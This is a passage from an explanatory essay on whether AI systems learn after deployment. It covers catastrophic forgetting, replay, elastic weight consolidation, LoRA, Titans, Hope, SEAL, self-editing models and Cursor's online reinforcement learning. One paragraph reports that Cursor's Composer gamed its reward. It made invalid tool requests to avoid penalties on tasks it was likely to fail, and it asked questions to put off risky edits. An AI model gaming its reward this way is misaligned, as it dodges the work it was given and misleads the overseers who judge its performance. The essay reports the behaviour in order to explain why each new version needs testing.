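The network could have done both tasks with weights of 1 and 2. Training missed that solution because the error on task B does not depend on performance on task A. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describe the same problem in large networks. They prefer the term "destructive adaptation" because they think "forgetting" misleadingly suggests that unused knowledge fades, when the new training destroys it.

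Another reason to keep the weights frozen is that calculating updates takes more computation and memory than producing an answer. Storage would also grow if the company kept a separate, changing copy for each user. For a million users, copies of Llama-3-70B would fill 140 million gigabytes. If everyone shared one changing copy, one user's mistakes or secrets could affect what the model told the others.

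Safety tests apply only to the version of a network that was tested, so updating its weights can invalidate the results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process as training a model, freezing its weights, evaluating it and then deploying it. *In-Cell Learning* ranks the loss of valid test results as the main drawback of updating a deployed model, ahead of computing time.

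### Replay, penalties and separate modules

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the small network alternates between the two tasks, its weights after each round of task B are 2 and 1, then 1.75 and 1.25, then about 1.56 and 1.44, and they continue towards 1 and 2. *In-Cell Learning* reports that a language model taught six tasks in a row kept only 19.3 per cent of what it had learned of the first. Replaying samples of the earlier tasks raised this to 84.8 per cent. However, a fixed set of rehearsal text was worse than none, because the model memorised it. Erden and Faltings add that a system that learns for years would have to store and replay more and more of its past.

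Another remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, trains the network to minimise

error on the new task + λ Σᵢ *Fᵢ* (*wᵢ* − *wᵢ*\*)²

where *wᵢ*\* is a weight's value after the old task, *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, task A depends on *w*₁ but not on *w*₂, whose input is 0. The penalty therefore holds *w*₁ at 1, and task B has to raise *w*₂ to 2, which solves both tasks. If task A had depended on both weights, the penalty would have held both back and the network would have learned less of task B. Erden and Faltings also object that many remedies need clear boundaries between tasks, which ordinary experience does not provide.

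Developers can also leave the old weights alone and put new learning in a separate module. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says each module takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, but that the method suits only small updates. In the example, a module could add 1 to each weight during task B, and switching it off would restore performance on task A exactly, though something has to decide when to switch it on.

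### Weights that change while the model reads

Some designs build the updating into the network. A test-time training layer contains a small inner network and trains it by gradient descent on the text as it arrives. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, a paper from Google, develop this idea into a long-term memory. For each token, the model computes a key and a value, and the memory network *M* tries to predict the value from the key. The size of the slope of its error, ∇ℓ, serves as a measure of surprise, and the weights change by

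*S* ← η*S* − θ∇ℓ

*M* ← (1 − α)*M* + *S*

θ controls how strongly the memory responds to a new surprise, η controls how much of an earlier surprise carries over, and α controls how much of its old contents the memory erases. The model sets all three based on the current input. The weights outside the memory stay fixed.

Erasing old contents helps the memory. In one test, models had to find a piece of information hidden in irrelevant text. The earlier test-time training layers, which have no erasing mechanism, scored 78.8 per cent with 2,000 tokens and zero with 16,000. The Titans memory scored 90.4 and 80.6 per cent. On another long-text test, removing the erasing step lowered Titans' accuracy from about 93 to 86 per cent. These models were small, with at most 760 million weights, and *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unclear design choices made the results difficult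 to reproduce.

It is debatable whether a Titans model still counts as frozen. Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, the key and value are both 1 three times in a row, θ is 0.1, and η and α are 0. The weight goes to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, the same values as the running estimate that could be either a weight or an activation. Behrouz and colleagues call the memory "a recurrent model in nature". If the software resets the memory before the next text, it erases what the memory learned, just as clearing a cache would. A network can therefore update some of its weights constantly without carrying anything from one conversation to the next.

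Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, add memories that change at different speeds. They compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia. The comparison understates the models' limitation, since Henry Molaison, who had this amnesia, kept new skills from one day to the next, which a frozen model without notes cannot do.

The Hope design has a chain of blocks that update on different schedules. If one block changes every 500 tokens and another every 8,000, the fast block changes 16 times for each change in the slow one. When new text overwrites something in the fast block, the slow one may still hold it, and in some versions training can restore it to the fast block. In one test, models studied two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated phrases from both into English. A model using ordinary in-context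 learning scored far worse than it did when it studied each language separately. Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched those separate scores. Its designers still say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved", because a network of limited size has to discard some information to make room for more.

### Models that write their own updates

In Titans and Hope, a fixed rule turns incoming text into weight changes. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), from MIT, gives the model more control over what it learns. Its system, SEAL, reads new material and writes its own training examples, called self-edits. A training program then uses them to update the weights. During development, an outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the model for self-edits that lead to better answers. This takes a lot of computation, because scoring a self-edit requires training on it and testing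 the result.

SEAL also showed forgetting when the researchers applied a series of self-edits. Its performance on the earlier material gradually declined, though it did not collapse. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this to the lack of any check before an edit takes effect, and adds a gate that tests each edit and rejects or scales down those that do too much damage.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights edited them directly, without a training program. It received its weights, its graded answers and the ability to run itself. It identified where it was making errors, tried edits on practice problems and kept those that helped. Its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 points, and it kept rising over eight consecutive sessions. The model also repaired a damaged copy of itself that could solve almost nothing, restoring it to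 more than 80 per cent of the original accuracy on image tasks. Smaller models in one family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

This is a good example of learning from consequences, because the model's own mistakes led to the changes that corrected them. People still supplied the problems and the grades, and the editing happened in separate sessions rather than during ordinary use.

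### Learning without changing the released file

*In-Cell Learning* tries to reconcile weight updates with safety tests. To save space, developers often store each weight as one of 16 codes. Suppose three neighbouring codes stand for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so training can move a weight from 0.3 to 0.33, slightly changing the network's behaviour, and the weight will still round to the released code. The method keeps every weight within its own interval and stores the changes in a separate file. Anyone can restore the tested model exactly by deleting that file, but the researchers do not claim that the old tests apply to the updated model.

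In one experiment, researchers taught six tasks in sequence to a model with 8 billion weights, using replay throughout. After every second task they rounded the weights again, which made room for more learning but produced a new version of the file. In two runs, the model retained at least 92.8 per cent of what it had first learned of each earlier task. But it became worse at learning new ones. Its score immediately after being taught a task fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the last in one run, and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other. Its general abilities also declined, with a drop of 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Preventing forgetting is therefore not enough to make a lifelong learner, since a network can keep its old knowledge but gradually lose the ability to add to it.

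### Do any widely used systems learn from live use?

Most language models in use do not keep updating their weights. S&P Global (2026) reports that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights while they produce answers, and Liu wrote in November 2026 that a language model "is trained once and frozen". In the best-documented exceptions, developers retrain the model on users' reactions and release new versions very often.

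One is Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, say that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its training, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

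0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*)

which is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent. The model therefore learns to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. The company releases a version, collects reactions to it and trains the next, with each release and round of data collection taking 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher.

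Cursor does the same with Composer, which writes and edits larger pieces of code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can use billions of tokens from user interactions to produce a new version every five hours. Cursor tests each version for serious loss of ability before release. In a comparison between versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

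Composer also learned behaviours its developers did not want. They had been discarding examples in which it made an invalid request to a tool, so it learned to avoid a penalty by making such requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The developers changed the reward in both cases. These behaviours are good evidence that the consequences of Composer's own actions shaped what it did, and they show why each new version needs testing.

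Recommendation systems can change even faster. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described a system called Monolith that trains continuously on users' behaviour. Every few minutes, it copies recently changed parameters to the machines that serve recommendations, without waiting for a complete new version. A user's clicks can therefore alter the network while people are using it. This is much closer to continuous learning than Cursor's updates are, although the training still happens on separate machines.

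### Continuous change or frequent replacement?

Suppose a programmer rejects one of Composer's edits at 9 a.m., and a new version trained on that rejection replaces the old one at 2 p.m. No running copy's weights change in between, and the rejection does nothing to improve the conversation in which the model made the mistake.

The delay alone does not disqualify Composer, because people also consolidate some of their memories later, during sleep, and we still say they learned that day. Composer differs more from a person in that it learns from pooled experience. The afternoon's version reflects many users' reactions to many copies, so one rejection has very little influence. Engineers also choose the reward, inspect the result and decide whether to release it. If they discard a version, whatever it learned never reaches a user.

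The table compares the designs by what changes, when, and what drives the change.

| System | What changes | When | What drives the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | A memory network inside the model | As it reads | Errors in predicting values from keys |
| Hope | Blocks with different update schedules | As it reads, at several speeds | Prediction errors |
| SEAL | The model's weights | After it writes a self-edit | Training on its own examples |
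| Liu's model | Weights that the model chooses | In separate sessions | Its graded answers |
| *In-Cell Learning* | Each weight, within a fixed interval | When the operator teaches it something | Material the operator supplies |
| Cursor's Tab and Composer | The model's weights | Between versions, hours apart | Users' reactions |

### Learning that people do for the machine

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) object mainly to the role engineers play in AI learning. They say that deployed AI models "learn essentially *nothing*" because people do the learning for them. Experts collect the data, choose the training method, monitor progress and build a new model when the old one no longer suits its surroundings. A toddler with a new toy does much of this alone. She may try things at random, copy another child, follow an instruction or stop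 to think, and she switches between these without anyone redesigning her.

Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns by observation and builds a model that predicts what will happen, much as babies become attuned to the sounds of their native language. System B learns by acting and observing the results, as babies do when they learn to walk. A's predictions let B plan, and B's actions give A more useful observations. System M controls both, using signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to set what they attend to, when they explore and which of them should be learning.

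Systems A and B keep changing throughout the agent's life, but System M stays fixed. An outer process, modelled on evolution, would set M and the starting points of A and B:

1. A set of parameters, playing the role of a genome, specifies a new agent.
2. The agent lives in a simulated environment, where A and B learn under M's control.
3. At the end of its life, the outer process scores how well it did.
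4. The outer process adjusts the genome and starts again.

Each simulated lifetime provides only one score, so the procedure might need millions of them. The researchers call their proposal a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away. They regard current methods of adapting a model during use as minor variations on a rigid system.

In their design, the component that decides how the agent learns stays frozen throughout the agent's life, and they suggest that animals have something similar. Their complaint also goes further than the lifetime-learning criterion, which doesn't require an agent to choose its training data. A sea slug in a conditioning experiment learns even though the experimenter decides what it encounters. "Essentially nothing" fairly describes what most deployed models retain permanently, but it is too strong if it includes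 what they pick up within a task, since a frozen network playing a bandit game finds the better arm without an engineer's help.

A system's weights can also change without the system being autonomous. Composer's weights may change several times a day, but people still run every stage of the process that Dupoux and colleagues want the machine to run for itself. Liu's model carries out more of that process itself, since it diagnoses its own failures and tests its corrections.

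### Do weight updates settle the question?

A network can keep updating its weights without learning anything. If software added small random numbers to the weights after every message, the network's behaviour would keep changing, but what users said would have no effect on how it changed. Real training can come close to this. *In-Cell Learning* reports an experiment in which a model was trained on eight libraries of Python code, one at a time. Its accuracy rose by 10.7 points on libraries where it had started below 28 per cent, but by only 2.7 points on one where it had started at 31.1 per cent. The training error fell normally there too, so someone who watched only the training would have thought the model was learning as much as before.

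At the other extreme, Hochreiter and colleagues' network learned new quadratic functions without changing its weights. If the lifetime-learning criterion is that experience changes the system's behaviour, this network meets it and the randomly changing one does not. Anyone who also requires weight updates needs to explain why it matters where the change is stored.

A conversation's state usually disappears, while a change to the weights can last for years and takes up no space in the context window. Knowledge in the weights may also combine more readily with everything else the model knows. *In-Cell Learning* reports that models could join facts from separate training sentences to answer questions whose answers the training text never stated. This is more than recitation, though a frozen model can also combine facts from its context. Byrnes makes the stronger claim that only continued weight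 updates can support years of growing expertise, but this concerns how much a system can learn rather than whether it learns.

Each weight update can also damage what the network has already learned, a weakness that stored records do not have. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards LifeSpan Cognitive Systems* that no single existing type of method can both absorb new experiences quickly and recall old ones accurately over the long term. They propose combining several types, so that a system would keep some past experiences in its weights and others elsewhere.

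Putting experience into shared weights can also make it harder to say whose experience it was. If a company trained its model on the conversation about Turin, the model might name the right airport in a new conversation without any note, but it might also do so for a stranger who asked about the same woman. A separate LoRA module for each user would avoid this. The large model underneath would stay frozen, and each user's agent would have a small set of weights trained only on its own conversations.
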